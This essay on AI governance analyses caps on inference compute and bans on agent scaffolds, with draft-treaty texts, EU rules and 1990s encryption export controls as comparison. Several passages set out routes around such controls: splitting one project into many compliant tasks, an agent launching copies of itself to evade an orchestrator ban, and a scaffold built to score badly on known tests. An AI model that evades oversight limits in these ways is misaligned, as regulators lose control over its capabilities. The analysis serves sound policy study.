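In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores flatten as token use rises for models released in every half-year, although on most of the four tests later models could use more tokens before their scores flattened. The curves average the ten best models at each level of token use, so some of the flattening may occur only because the models that use the most tokens aren't the best ones. The data also leave out repeated sampling with a checker, which is how many scaffolds use their extra computation.

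Ord points to OpenAI's o3, which made use of 10,000 times as much computation as the company's small model o1-mini, as a sign that plateaus can move. But the two models have different weights, so the comparison shows that developers can train models to make better use of inference, and a halt would restrict such training.

Some evidence suggests that extra inference helps weaker models least on the hardest work. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much computation to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, multiplying the number of tokens by a given factor added about five times as many points to the larger model's score as to the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service, the smaller model gained more. Each of these estimates rests on only two settings, low and high reasoning effort. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*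 (2025) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model, where extra inference beats extra training only if the task is easy enough and the system scoring the answers is good.

Where to set a cap on computation per task depends partly on where performance plateaus. If most tasks plateau at 1,000 times normal inference, a cap at 10,000 times would not affect them. It would restrict only work that keeps improving with more computation, such as mathematics and coding, which includes finding software flaws to attack.

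### Limiting a task, a system or a customer

A limit on inference can cap the total computation used for a task, the speed at which a system runs, or the money a customer spends.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a version of the first. They would convert unusually heavy inference into training and add it to the model's total. Their baseline is the inference of a "compute-optimal" model, meaning one whose size gives the best performance for its training budget. By a common rule, such a model trains on about 20 tokens per weight. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then have roughly 90 billion weights and use about 1.8 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. Pistillo and Villalobos round this to 10^11. In their example, a developer uses 10^15 instead, which they treat as equal to two more orders of training. The model then counts as a 10^26 model and falls under the EU's rules for systemic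 risk. (They call the increase three orders, but it is four.)

The idea is reasonable, but the baseline doesn't work as written. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute per request, but their baseline of 10^11 operations is roughly the computation for a single token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.8 × 10^14 operations, or 1,800 times the baseline, so by their conversion a model could cross the EU threshold by writing a page and a half of text. A usable rule would need to set a normal length for a whole answer, which is hard because a chat reply takes a few hundred tokens and a coding agent may process millions.

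Aguirre proposes capping the rate of computation at 10^20 FLOP per second, in addition to capping the total computation behind any output at 10^27 FLOP. He calculates the rate by dividing the computation a system uses to produce its next output by the time since its last one. The rate cap equals the speed of about 100,000 H100s at 10^15 FLOP per second each. A system running that fast would take 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, to reach the total cap. Aguirre estimates that a newer B200 chip does about ten times as much inference as an H100 and costs around $50,000, so the rate cap would allow about half a billion dollars' worth of B200s.

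A system limited to 10^20 FLOP per second could run ten million copies of a small model, since a copy with 100 billion weights that writes 50 tokens a second needs 10^13 FLOP per second. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent socially disruptive AI "unless it is quite low". Limiting a permitted model to a thousand copies would require a cap of 10^16 FLOP per second, about the speed of ten H100s, and that cap would apply to the servers of many ordinary businesses.

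A spending limit is the simplest of the three to apply, because companies that sell hosted access already bill their customers, but it also goes out of date fastest. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one broad set of tests at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year, with wide variation between levels. At that rate, $10,000 of work this year would cost about $140 next year, so a fixed dollar limit would soon restrict almost nothing. Customers can also open several accounts, and people who run released weights on their own chips don't receive a bill to which a limit could apply.

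### One project as a thousand tasks

Suppose a law allows 10^18 FLOP per task. A model with 100 billion weights, using two operations per weight for each token, could then process five million tokens per task. A security company wants an agent to look for flaws in a program with 1,000 modules. The project needs about four billion tokens, or 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 800 times the cap.

1. An orchestrating program submits 1,000 separate requests, one for each module. Each uses four million tokens, or 8 × 10^17 FLOP, and complies.
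2. Each agent saves a report of 1,000 tokens to a folder.
3. A final request asks an agent to read the folder and find flaws that involve several modules. The reports come to a million tokens, which take 2 × 10^17 FLOP to read. This request complies too.

The company has done nothing strange. A sensible engineer would divide the work in this way even without a cap.

Most of Osogami's objections to limits on inference apply to this example. The thousand agents can work in parallel, perhaps under different customers' names. The last agent reads stored results that took far more computation to produce than to read. Nobody can say whether the project was one task or 1,001. If the company fine-tunes a model on the successful reports, later runs will need less inference for the same work.

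A regulator could add up all requests that serve the same purpose, but would then have to decide which requests those are. If the company reuses its reports next year to check a new version of the program, the computation that produced them might count toward both projects or only the first.

Under Aguirre's accounting, the final report's total would include the computation behind all the earlier ones, more than 8 × 10^20 FLOP, and would exceed the cap. (His totals also include the model's training, so his own cap has to be far higher than the one in this example.) But the count stops where a person makes a significant change to the input. Someone could spend ten minutes rewriting each of the 1,000 reports, about 170 hours or a month's work in total, and then argue that the final task had started from human text.

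The same accounting can also overcount. Suppose an agent writes software that ten thousand other programs come to use. The total for any other agent whose work depends on that software would include the computation used to write it, plus the computation behind any software the first agent had used. Totals would grow each year even if nobody did anything more ambitious.

Splitting a task loses information. A 1,000-token report leaves out most of what an agent saw in four million tokens, so if two agents each review one module, both reports may miss a flaw that depends on small details in the two. A per-task cap would therefore most restrict work that needs one long line of reasoning, such as a difficult proof, and would barely slow work that divides well, where groups of agents already do best.

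### Limits that need no definition of a task

The best reply to Osogami's objections is to cap a cluster's speed or number of chips instead of its computation per task. Such a cap applies to everything the cluster does, however its owner divides the work into tasks. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, perform at most 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, or about 5 × 10^23 a year across all tasks.

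Even a coarse cap makes it harder to get more capability from a permitted model. By Ord's rule, cutting someone's available inference compute by a factor of 27 is equivalent to losing one order of magnitude of training compute, and cutting it by a factor of 1,000 is equivalent to losing about two. A cap also limits extra attempts, longer reasoning and larger groups of agents without anyone having to tell them apart.

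But if such a cap is high enough not to restrict ordinary businesses, it limits the amount of work much more than its quality. At peak speed, sixteen H100s could finish the security company's whole project in 14 hours. If a normal answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, one of Ord's heavily amplified answers, with 10,000 times the inference, takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about two minutes on the same chips at peak speed. Real chips run below their peak, so several minutes is more likely, but that still allows a few hundred such answers a day.

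A few hundred answers are enough for some dangerous uses of AI. Ord points out in his revised essay that someone who has stolen a model to get information about chemical or biological weapons needs good performance on only a small number of tasks. A chip limit is more useful against projects that need huge amounts of work, such as attacking thousands of organisations at once or running the many experiments that AI research requires.

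A cap on speed also has to define which system it applies to. Ten clusters just under the cap can work on one project by exchanging files. Aguirre suggests that chips could carry a list of the chips they may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. That limit suits training, where chips have to exchange huge amounts of data, but agents cooperate by sending each other text. A hundred copies of an agent, each writing 50 tokens a second, produce about 20 kilobytes a second, which a home internet connection can carry. A government would have to add up the speed of all the clusters one owner controls, and it could still miss several owners working together.

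None of these caps restricts a scaffold that gets better results from the same computation. Hu and colleagues added parts to a minimal coding scaffold that raised one model's ProgramBench score by 7.4 points with 16% more prompt tokens. By Ord's rule, 16% more inference is equivalent to only about 11% more training.

### The effect on ordinary use

Most people would not notice the cap of 10^18 FLOP per task, because a chat reply uses a tiny fraction of it. On the coding benchmark that Dan and colleagues repaired, two models used between 1.3 and 3.6 million tokens per solved task, so a typical software repair would fit within the five million tokens that the cap allows a model with 100 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would get only 500,000 tokens and would often run out. This would give people a reason to run smaller models for longer, or to split up jobs that a single agent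 would do better.

A strict cap per task would most affect people with long, hard problems. It would rule out runs like those of Google's co-mathematician, which worked on some research problems for up to 48 hours with no limit on tokens. A spending limit would at least treat rich and poor customers more equally, since Ord notes that OpenAI has charged ten times as much for the version of its models that uses the most inference.

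Aguirre's cap on computation speed would barely affect ordinary users. It adds computation together only when the outputs depend on one another, so a provider running millions of separate conversations shouldn't have to count them as one total.

A cap on the total number of chips would affect everyone, probably soon. Emberson and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If a government froze the number of chips, prices would rise and the uses people would pay least for would end first. A school might lose its tutoring program before a bank lost its trading agents.

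Even if the number of chips were frozen, agents could do more work each year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If more efficient models and software account for the difference, the same chips could do about 1.8 times as much agent work each year. To keep the amount of agent work constant, a government would have to switch off more than two fifths of the remaining chips every year for as long as the efficiency gains continued.

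## Defining forbidden scaffold work

Limits on computation would not stop someone from getting more out of a permitted model by writing a better scaffold. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to forbid some scaffold work directly, and the legal text would have to distinguish that work from ordinary programming. The closest existing attempt is Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which restricts research.

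### What Article VIII restricts

The article applies only to research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make compliance harder to verify. It lists four classes:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI systems, if they would greatly raise capability or greatly cut the computation needed
- methods for spreading training across many sites so that it can happen outside monitored facilities, or for evading the FLOP limits
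- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft exempts research on specific applications if it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". It encourages such work, including in medical diagnostics, drug discovery and climate modelling.

A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as Controlled or Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prohibit Banned research at home and could not assist it anywhere, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The draft leaves the division to distinguish the two categories and gives no test for doing so. The division would also answer researchers' questions and could change the boundaries.

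The United States and China could veto changes, but the head of the technical body could use the thirty-day emergency power to change the boundary of restricted research immediately, which could make a kind of scaffold work illegal overnight.

### Training in the text, inference in the commentary

All four classes concern training or chips, and building a scaffold involves neither. But Scher and colleagues write in their notes on the article that the ban would need to cover any research that might make AI more capable, including "advances in the algorithms used in pre-training, post-training, and inference". A new way for an agent to search through possible solutions could easily count as an inference algorithm.

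The article's wording leaves some room for this broader reading. Restricted research "includes" the four classes, so an official could treat them as examples and add anything else that materially advances toward superintelligence. A scaffold builder could reply that commentary can clarify the text but can't add a fifth class to it. The draft's exclusion for methods such as prompting, which leave a model's parameters unchanged, would be of limited help to the builder because it is part of the definition of "methods used to create frontier models", a term that Article VIII doesn't use.

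Article I forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", which would include a scaffold. But the draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so a government that waited for a scaffolded system to meet that definition would act too late.

A related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Much of the wording is the same, but this text restricts five classes of research and does not exempt applications. The additional class is research into AI paradigms other than machine learning. A majority of a fifteen-country council could approve changes to the boundaries, so neither the United States nor China would have a veto.

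The first class in the If Anyone Builds It draft covers improvements to the methods used to create frontier models that would increase capabilities or make AI "development, deployment, or use" more efficient. According to the notes, the drafters chose these words because the distinction between training and inference may become less clear, so they apparently wanted to cover inference. But the words describe only what an improvement achieves. The definition of the methods still excludes anything that leaves the parameters unchanged, which rules out most work on inference.

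That definition does include generating data. Improving a scaffold could therefore be restricted research if the developer does it to produce trajectories for training a frontier model, but the same improvement made for a customer would not be.

### Six cases

The table shows how both drafts apply to six kinds of scaffold work. The narrow reading of the draft by Scher and colleagues treats its four classes as a complete list, while the broad reading treats them as examples and follows the commentary.

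| Scaffold work | Scher and colleagues, narrow reading | Scher and colleagues, broad reading | If Anyone Builds It draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-line loop with a shell | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| A memory store | Escapes | Unclear | Escapes |
| An orchestrator for 1,000 copies | Escapes | Unclear | Escapes |
| An automatic prompt optimiser | Unclear | Probably caught | Escapes |
| A drug-discovery agent | Escapes | Unclear | Escapes |
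| A scaffold rewritten by a model | Unclear | Probably caught | Escapes, unless it generates training data |

The loop is allowed on every reading because it is not new. Programmers have published many such loops, and copying one isn't research. On the broad reading, the first person to build an agent loop might have been doing restricted research, but everyone since has only used a known tool. Article VIII restricts new discoveries, so a powerful scaffold published the day before the treaty takes effect would stay legal to use.

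A memory store can be as simple as a file of the agent's notes, and no sensible official would ban that. A new method for deciding what the agent should remember is closer to research on inference, and it could matter a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. But a programmer gradually improving such a file would have no obvious point to stop and ask for permission.

The orchestrator is not restricted under the narrow reading, because the second class covers distributed training and the orchestrator only distributes inference. Under the broad reading, a new coordination method might count as restricted research, but running a published orchestrator would not. The number of copies makes no difference under either reading, even though it may be the main reason for concern.

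A prompt optimiser tries many versions of a model's instructions and keeps the ones that score best. The first class covers methods for training AI "systems", and the draft defines AI as a whole computational system. An official could therefore argue that a program that automatically tunes the whole system against a score is training it. The optimiser's author could point out that, under the draft's definition, a training run must optimise a neural network's parameters. Some optimisers are harder to classify because they use the same mathematics as training to adjust a list of numbers that the model receives in place of words.

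Drug discovery is one of the exempt applications, but an agent built for it may have the same loop, memory and orchestrator as a general-purpose agent, with different instructions. If its developers invent a better way to plan a year of experiments, they may have advanced a general capability and lost the exemption. A strict official could therefore stop valuable medical research, while a lenient one could let a company develop general scaffolds under a medical label.

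A scaffold rewritten by a model is closest to the self-improvement that MIRI wants to prevent. The broad reading probably forbids it, though the person responsible may not know in advance that they are breaking the rule. Someone could leave a search like Xu's running overnight for a few hundred dollars without knowing what it would find. Under Article IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would have to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries. These channels help only if the person realises that the new scaffold is more than a routine improvement.

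The draft restricts the use and supply of scaffolds more clearly than the writing of them. Research on banned training methods is illegal whether a person or an AI agent does it. Article VIII also forbids assisting Banned research by "providing controlled tools", though the draft does not define "controlled tools". If the technical body listed certain scaffolds as controlled tools, supplying one to a group that works on banned training methods would break the rules, even if writing it had been legal.

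### Function, purpose, effect or scale

A new clause for scaffolds could define the forbidden work by what the software does. It might forbid running a model repeatedly with access to a shell unless a person approves each step. Programmers could easily check their own code against this, but the clause would also forbid most coding agents, including the one that repaired the shop's checkout page.

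A narrower definition based on function would be easy to get around. If the law forbade orchestrators but permitted single agents with a shell, an agent could run a command to start a second copy of itself and share notes with it through a file. The two would then be working as a group, although nobody had written an orchestrator. A ban on scaffolds that rewrite themselves has the same weakness, because an agent that can edit files may be able to edit the files it runs from.

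The law could define the work by its purpose and forbid building scaffolds to automate AI research or attack computer systems. This would still allow the shop's work. It would work best against companies, whose plans and internal messages show what they intended. But it would also forbid the work of evaluators who build the strongest attack scaffold they can to find out whether a model has crossed a red line. Exempting evaluators would give other developers a reason to call themselves evaluators.

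The bigger gap is that a general-purpose scaffold has no particular purpose until someone gives it a task. For training, the draft by Scher and colleagues removes the need to prove intent by presuming that unauthorised development beyond its training limits is aimed at superintelligence. Scaffold work breaks no training limit, so it would not trigger this presumption.

Defining forbidden scaffolds by their measured effect would track the danger most closely. The law might forbid any scaffold that raises a permitted model's score on a suite of dangerous tasks by more than ten points. Whether a scaffold exceeded that limit would depend heavily on the baseline scaffold it was compared with. Wang and Huang's scaffold, run on the largest model they tested, was slightly ahead of one rival and far ahead of another. Simple repairs could also exceed the limit, since Xu's largest gain came mostly from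 shortening search results that had made the agent crash.

The government could avoid the baseline problem by limiting the final score instead of the gain, but the same scaffold would then be legal with one model and illegal with another. Under either version, a developer would have to build the scaffold to find out whether building it was legal. Someone could evade the rule by making the scaffold do badly on the known tests, or by publishing it in two parts that each stay below the limit.

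Scale of deployment is the easiest of the four to measure. A law could require a licence to run more than 1,000 copies of a model at once, which would exempt hobbyists and most small businesses. A telephone company would need a licence to run 5,000 agents that answer billing questions, but nobody would need one to run a single agent that spends a month looking for a flaw in a power grid's software. A developer could also create and publish a dangerous scaffold without running more than ten copies of a model.

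I think a definition based on both effect and scale would work best. Anyone could write a scaffold, but an organisation that runs agents above a certain scale would have to test whether its whole system crosses a red line. This would put the cost of testing on organisations that can afford it and avoid making ordinary programming an offence. But it would do little about small groups using models with released weights, who could do serious damage while staying below the limit.

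### The EU's one-third rule

EU law already makes some companies responsible for other developers' models that they modify. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a company becomes the provider of a model it modifies only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

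A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP if the model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The Commission expects that few modifications reach these levels at present. A company that reaches them with a model that poses no systemic risk has duties only for its own changes, such as documenting the new training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to such models.

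Scaffolding will almost certainly never reach the one-third mark. An ordinary scaffold adds nothing to the count, because it updates no weights. Under the Commission's stricter count for systemic-risk models, a regulator might try to include an automated search for a better scaffold. But if the original training took 10^25 FLOP, a company would need about 80,000 searches the size of Xu's to reach a third of it.

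However, the one-third figure is only an indication. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment. The guidelines also distinguish a model from the AI system built around it. A company that puts someone else's model in a scaffold and sells the result may therefore be the provider of that system, with separate duties, without becoming the provider of the model. This may be so even when the scaffold greatly increases the model's abilities, which might seem to meet the underlying test of a significant change.

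The European Commission makes anyone who makes large changes to a model responsible for them because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how those changes will affect systemic risk. This is a good reason, and it applies equally to scaffolds written by outsiders. The original provider of a systemic-risk model has to keep assessing it for as long as it is in use and can account for its own new scaffolds, but it can't anticipate every scaffold that customers will write.

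A great advantage of the one-third test is that scaffold builders can build tools, memory and orchestrators without asking whether they have legally created a new model. A treaty that copied the test would give them the same certainty, but it would not restrict scaffolds at all.

### Whether a vague rule can still deter

Supporters of Article VIII could reply that a rule doesn't need a precise boundary to change behaviour. Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so governments could start with limits on funding and publication. Company lawyers tend to keep their clients well away from an uncertain line. A vague rule also makes it harder to design a scaffold that is barely legal, and an expert body can respond to inventions the drafters did not foresee.

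In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration makes everyday decisions about which nuclear information the law restricts, including information that private companies create. Scher and colleagues want the Research Controls division to do the same for AI research.

This reply is fairly convincing for the leading AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that these companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They have the strongest models and a lot to lose, and they could ask the division for a ruling before starting a project. If the rule made them drop their most ambitious work on self-improving scaffolds, it would have achieved something even without prosecutions.

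The argument is much less convincing for everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Many of them could write the 100-line loop, and the division could not advise them all. A vague rule would mostly deter the cautious people among them, who are the least likely to build something dangerous.

The nuclear comparison is also weaker for scaffolds. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is restricted unless the government releases it. Whether this is compatible with free speech remains unresolved. But people who work on weapons know they are near a restricted subject, while a programmer who gives a customer-service agent a better memory has no warning that the work might be restricted.

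Scher and colleagues also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary limits on their research that prohibited particular experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Asilomar shows that scientists may accept a specific prohibition, but it is little evidence that they would follow a vague one.

A vague definition would do more harm if the penalties were severe. The If Anyone Builds It draft suggests the Atomic Energy Act as a possible template for cases where deterrence requires severe penalties. Under that law, sharing restricted data with treasonous intent can carry the death penalty. Even a much milder criminal penalty would lead sensible companies to abandon harmless projects near an unclear boundary. The expert body could publish detailed rulings to reassure them, but those rulings might also reveal which techniques are worth copying.

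Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. A similar list for scaffolds could reduce this problem by permitting common tools, simple memory stores and small groups of agents without requiring an application. The expert body would then judge only unusual work at organisations with the strongest models, such as a large automated search for better general-purpose scaffolds. Those organisations could realistically ask for a ruling before they start. The list would not stop someone from running a banned scaffold privately on released weights, so deterring that person would depend on the chance of getting caught.

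## What 1990s encryption export controls show about restricting software

For much of the 1990s, the United States tried to stop encryption software from spreading abroad. This software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the government feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their communications. Anyone with a copy of the software could make another for almost nothing, and the same is true of a scaffold. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

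### From munition to ordinary export

American law treated encryption as a weapon. The US Munitions List covered tanks, body armour and radar, and also software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information" (quoted by Judge Richey in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996). Exporting anything on the list required a licence from the State Department.

The best-known investigation concerned PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), Philip Zimmermann's program for encrypting messages. In June 1991 somebody posted it to Usenet, an international network of discussion groups, and federal prosecutors in California later spent three years investigating Zimmermann. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that he maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the Internet. The prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without explaining why. One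 of them, William Keane, warned against concluding that the Internet was "now free for export" (McCullagh, *Zimmermann case is dropped*, 1996).

The State Department treated printed code differently from code on a disk. In 1994 Philip Karn asked the department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book that prints the source code (the program text that programmers write) for several ciphers. The department decided that anyone could export the book but that a diskette with the same code was a munition. The following year, according to Phreak FM (2026), MIT Press published the complete source code of PGP as a book. A reader abroad could type or scan the pages to get a working program. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted* thought it foolish to say that Zimmermann had broken the law when anyone could send the same code abroad in print.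 They also called the law unenforceable because the technology was already circulating worldwide.

In November 1996 President Clinton transferred control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which regulates exports of civilian goods. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) kept only encryption products designed or adapted for military use on the Munitions List. In a memorandum explaining the change, the White House (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the importance of the encryption market to the American economy.

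The controls continued after the transfer. Clinton (1996) wrote in his order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, that the government had to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity" rather than any information it might convey. Export law normally required officials to consider whether foreign companies already sold a similar product, but Clinton set that requirement aside for encryption, saying the relevant facts were classified.

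The Commerce Department's export office set the terms in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996):

- Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for export after a single review, which might take seven days.
- Products with keys of up to 56 bits could also qualify, but only until the end of 1998 and only if the company committed itself to key recovery. It had to renew its permission every six months by showing progress.
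- Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length, according to a policy summary from IEEE (1996).

Key recovery lets officials with legal authority read encrypted messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge. The government was therefore using export permission to get companies to build this access into their products. Americans remained free to use any encryption within the United States.

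This bargain lasted about two years. In December 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration stopped requiring key-recovery plans and progress reviews. Its *Revisions to Encryption Items* (January 2000) allowed exports of encryption with any key length to companies and individuals in most of the world, usually after a technical review. Programmers could publish open-source encryption code online without review if they emailed the government its location.

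### A limit that officials could measure

A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. The table is based on a computer that tries a billion keys a second.

| Key length (bits) | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 56 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
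| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

An engineer can usually find the key length in a product's documentation or code, and the government could set the limit low enough for its own computers to try every possible key. A computer a thousand times faster can search keys about ten bits longer in the same time, so officials could permit longer keys as computers improved and still read the messages.

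Even a limit on key length required judgement. Key lengths are comparable only between ciphers of the same general type, so the 2000 rules had separate thresholds of 56 bits for some ciphers, 512 bits for one kind of key exchange and 112 bits for another. A long key is also no help if the cipher has a flaw. And someone could apply a permitted 56-bit cipher three times with different keys, making the encryption far harder to break. Officials dealt with such problems by limiting exports to "56-bit key length DES or equivalent strength" (DES was the standard American cipher) and reviewing each product.

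Scaffolds have no measure comparable to the length of an encryption key. Lines of code would be a useless measure, since a very short scaffold can do almost as well as a full framework, and the number of agents would be little better. The points a scaffold adds to a test score depend on the model, the tasks and the baseline, whereas a 56-bit key is equally strong on every computer that uses it.

A government restricting AI models would also have to make its limits stricter over time, because better scaffolds make an existing model more capable. With encryption, faster computers let the government relax its limit on keys.

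The export rules restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that is very hard to reverse. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed this and wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that turns any such function into a cipher, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. A scaffold rule that forbids orchestrators but permits a single agent with a shell would have the same weakness, because the agent can start copies of itself.

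### Code as speech

When Bernstein asked the US State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, it told him that he needed a licence for the program, for an academic paper about it and for a set of instructions in plain English. He sued, arguing that the rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Karn sued over his diskette, and Peter Junger, a law professor, sued because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, but the courts ruled differently in each of the three cases.

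Karn lost. Judge Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered source code. He upheld the control because the government was trying to protect its intelligence gathering, not suppress ideas. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the same code from the book or the Internet. Richey replied that this was a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which courts should not second-guess. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the rules had changed.

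Bernstein won, at least for a few months. The three appeal judges, Fletcher, Bright and Nelson (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, split two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get permission before they publish. They objected to three features of it:

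- It applied directly to scientific expression.
- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific test.
- The rules set a 90-day deadline, but it stopped applying if officials referred the application to the President, and an applicant who lost could not go to court.

The majority called its holding narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it left open the status of object code, the version that a computer runs directly. Judge Nelson argued in dissent that encryption source code is mainly a tool for building a machine, and that most people want to use it rather than discuss it.

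The ruling has no force as precedent, although it is often remembered for establishing that code is speech. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then changed its rules again, and the court returned the case to the lower court in April 2000 without rehearing it.

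That same month, another appeals court decided Junger's case. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) wrote for a unanimous court that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But he added that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would directly reduce it. Martin did not decide whether the encryption rules met that test, because the government had just changed them.

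These cases matter most for scaffolds if a government requires permission to publish them. The source code of an agent loop is as readable as Snuffle's. Much of a scaffold may also be instructions to the model in ordinary English, and the Bernstein majority thought Bernstein's English instructions had an even stronger claim to protection than his program. Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty would raise some of the same objections because it leaves so much to the judgement of an expert body. An American court that followed the Bernstein majority would probably object to such a vague standard, while one that followed Richey might leave the matter to the President.

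A government could answer some of these objections with specific criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal to a court. It could also argue that publishing a particular scaffold would cause immediate and irreparable harm to the country. The Bernstein majority described this exception to the ban on prior restraints as extremely narrow, and the US government did not claim it for encryption. A forecast that a scaffold might someday help a model cross a red line would be weak evidence of such harm.

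The cases are a much weaker guide to rules on running software than to rules on publishing it. All three plaintiffs wanted to distribute code, and none of the rulings established a right to run a program. A rule that let people publish any scaffold but required a licence to run 1,000 agents would raise a different legal question. The First Amendment also binds only American governments, so other countries that signed a treaty could restrict publication under their own laws.

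### What the controls achieved

The controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading. PGP had been on Usenet for more than five years when Clinton signed his order. He kept the controls even where similar products "are or appear to be available" from foreign sources. The law firm Reed Smith (2000) reported that American software companies had complained about restrictions on fairly weak encryption that customers could readily get abroad.

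The export controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products. In 1996, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* argued that international communications remained vulnerable because the dominant American manufacturers had to design their products to meet the export limits. The Center was campaigning against the controls and gave no measure of the delay, but its argument is plausible. Although a determined person could find PGP, most people used whatever encryption came with their software, and a company that sold the same program worldwide had a reason to put weak encryption in every copy.

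Researchers found better evidence of this effect in 2015, when they published two attacks called FREAK and Logjam. Browsers and web servers of the 1990s had included weak "export-grade" settings to comply with the American rules, and many still supported them. An attack worked roughly like this:

1. A browser asks a server for a secure connection.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network between them changes the request, so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
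3. The server still supports the old setting and replies with a 512-bit key, and the browser accepts it.
4. The attacker breaks the key, which was feasible by 2015 with rented computers, and can then read or alter the traffic.

FREAK exploited a flaw in how some browsers handled one key-exchange method, and Logjam exploited a weakness in how the connection protocol handled another. The attacks could affect Americans as well as foreigners, fifteen years after the government had relaxed the rules. Developers share the blame, since they could have removed the weak settings in 2000. But the settings existed because of the controls, and they show that a restriction can remain in software long after its legal purpose has gone.

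A full assessment would also count what the government gained. If weak products let American agencies read more foreign messages for several years, the controls may have been worthwhile for the government even though some strong encryption still got abroad. Outsiders can't tell, because the agencies have kept most of the relevant evidence secret. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the delay came from the controls rather than from slow computers or low customer interest.

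The government gave up trying to control what private users could get, but kept some control over sensitive buyers and products. In January 2000 it still required a licence for many exports to foreign governments, a technical review before most sales, and reports on some exports afterwards. It also kept its restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Later that year, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the distinction between government and private buyers for the European Union and eight other countries. Encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list, and military encryption is still on the Munitions List.

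### How scaffolds compare with encryption

Kapoor and Narayanan cite the encryption controls as a warning about restricting AI, while MIRI cites arms-export rules as a precedent for restricting dangerous research. This history can lend some support to either view, depending on which features a scaffold shares with encryption.

Agent scaffolds are about as easy to copy as encryption software. A scaffold can be as short as the encryption program Snuffle, and anyone could print it in a book. A government has its best chance of restricting either one before it is published, and almost no chance afterwards.

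Many more people can write a scaffold than can design a good cipher. Cipher design takes specialist mathematics, and an amateur's design is likely to have flaws that an expert can find. A basic agent loop takes an afternoon to write, and models can write scaffolds too. Even if every human author obeyed the law, someone who didn't know enough to write a better scaffold could ask a permitted model for one.

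Foreign supply undermined the encryption controls because the United States restricted its own companies while others could sell or give away similar products. In 2000 some companies worried that the European Union might let encryption move freely between its members and certain other countries, and the Commerce Department promised to act if that put American exporters at a disadvantage. A worldwide treaty banning certain scaffolds would reduce this problem, but it would have to include nearly every country where people can program. It would also restrict domestic use, while the encryption rules let Americans write and use any cipher at home.

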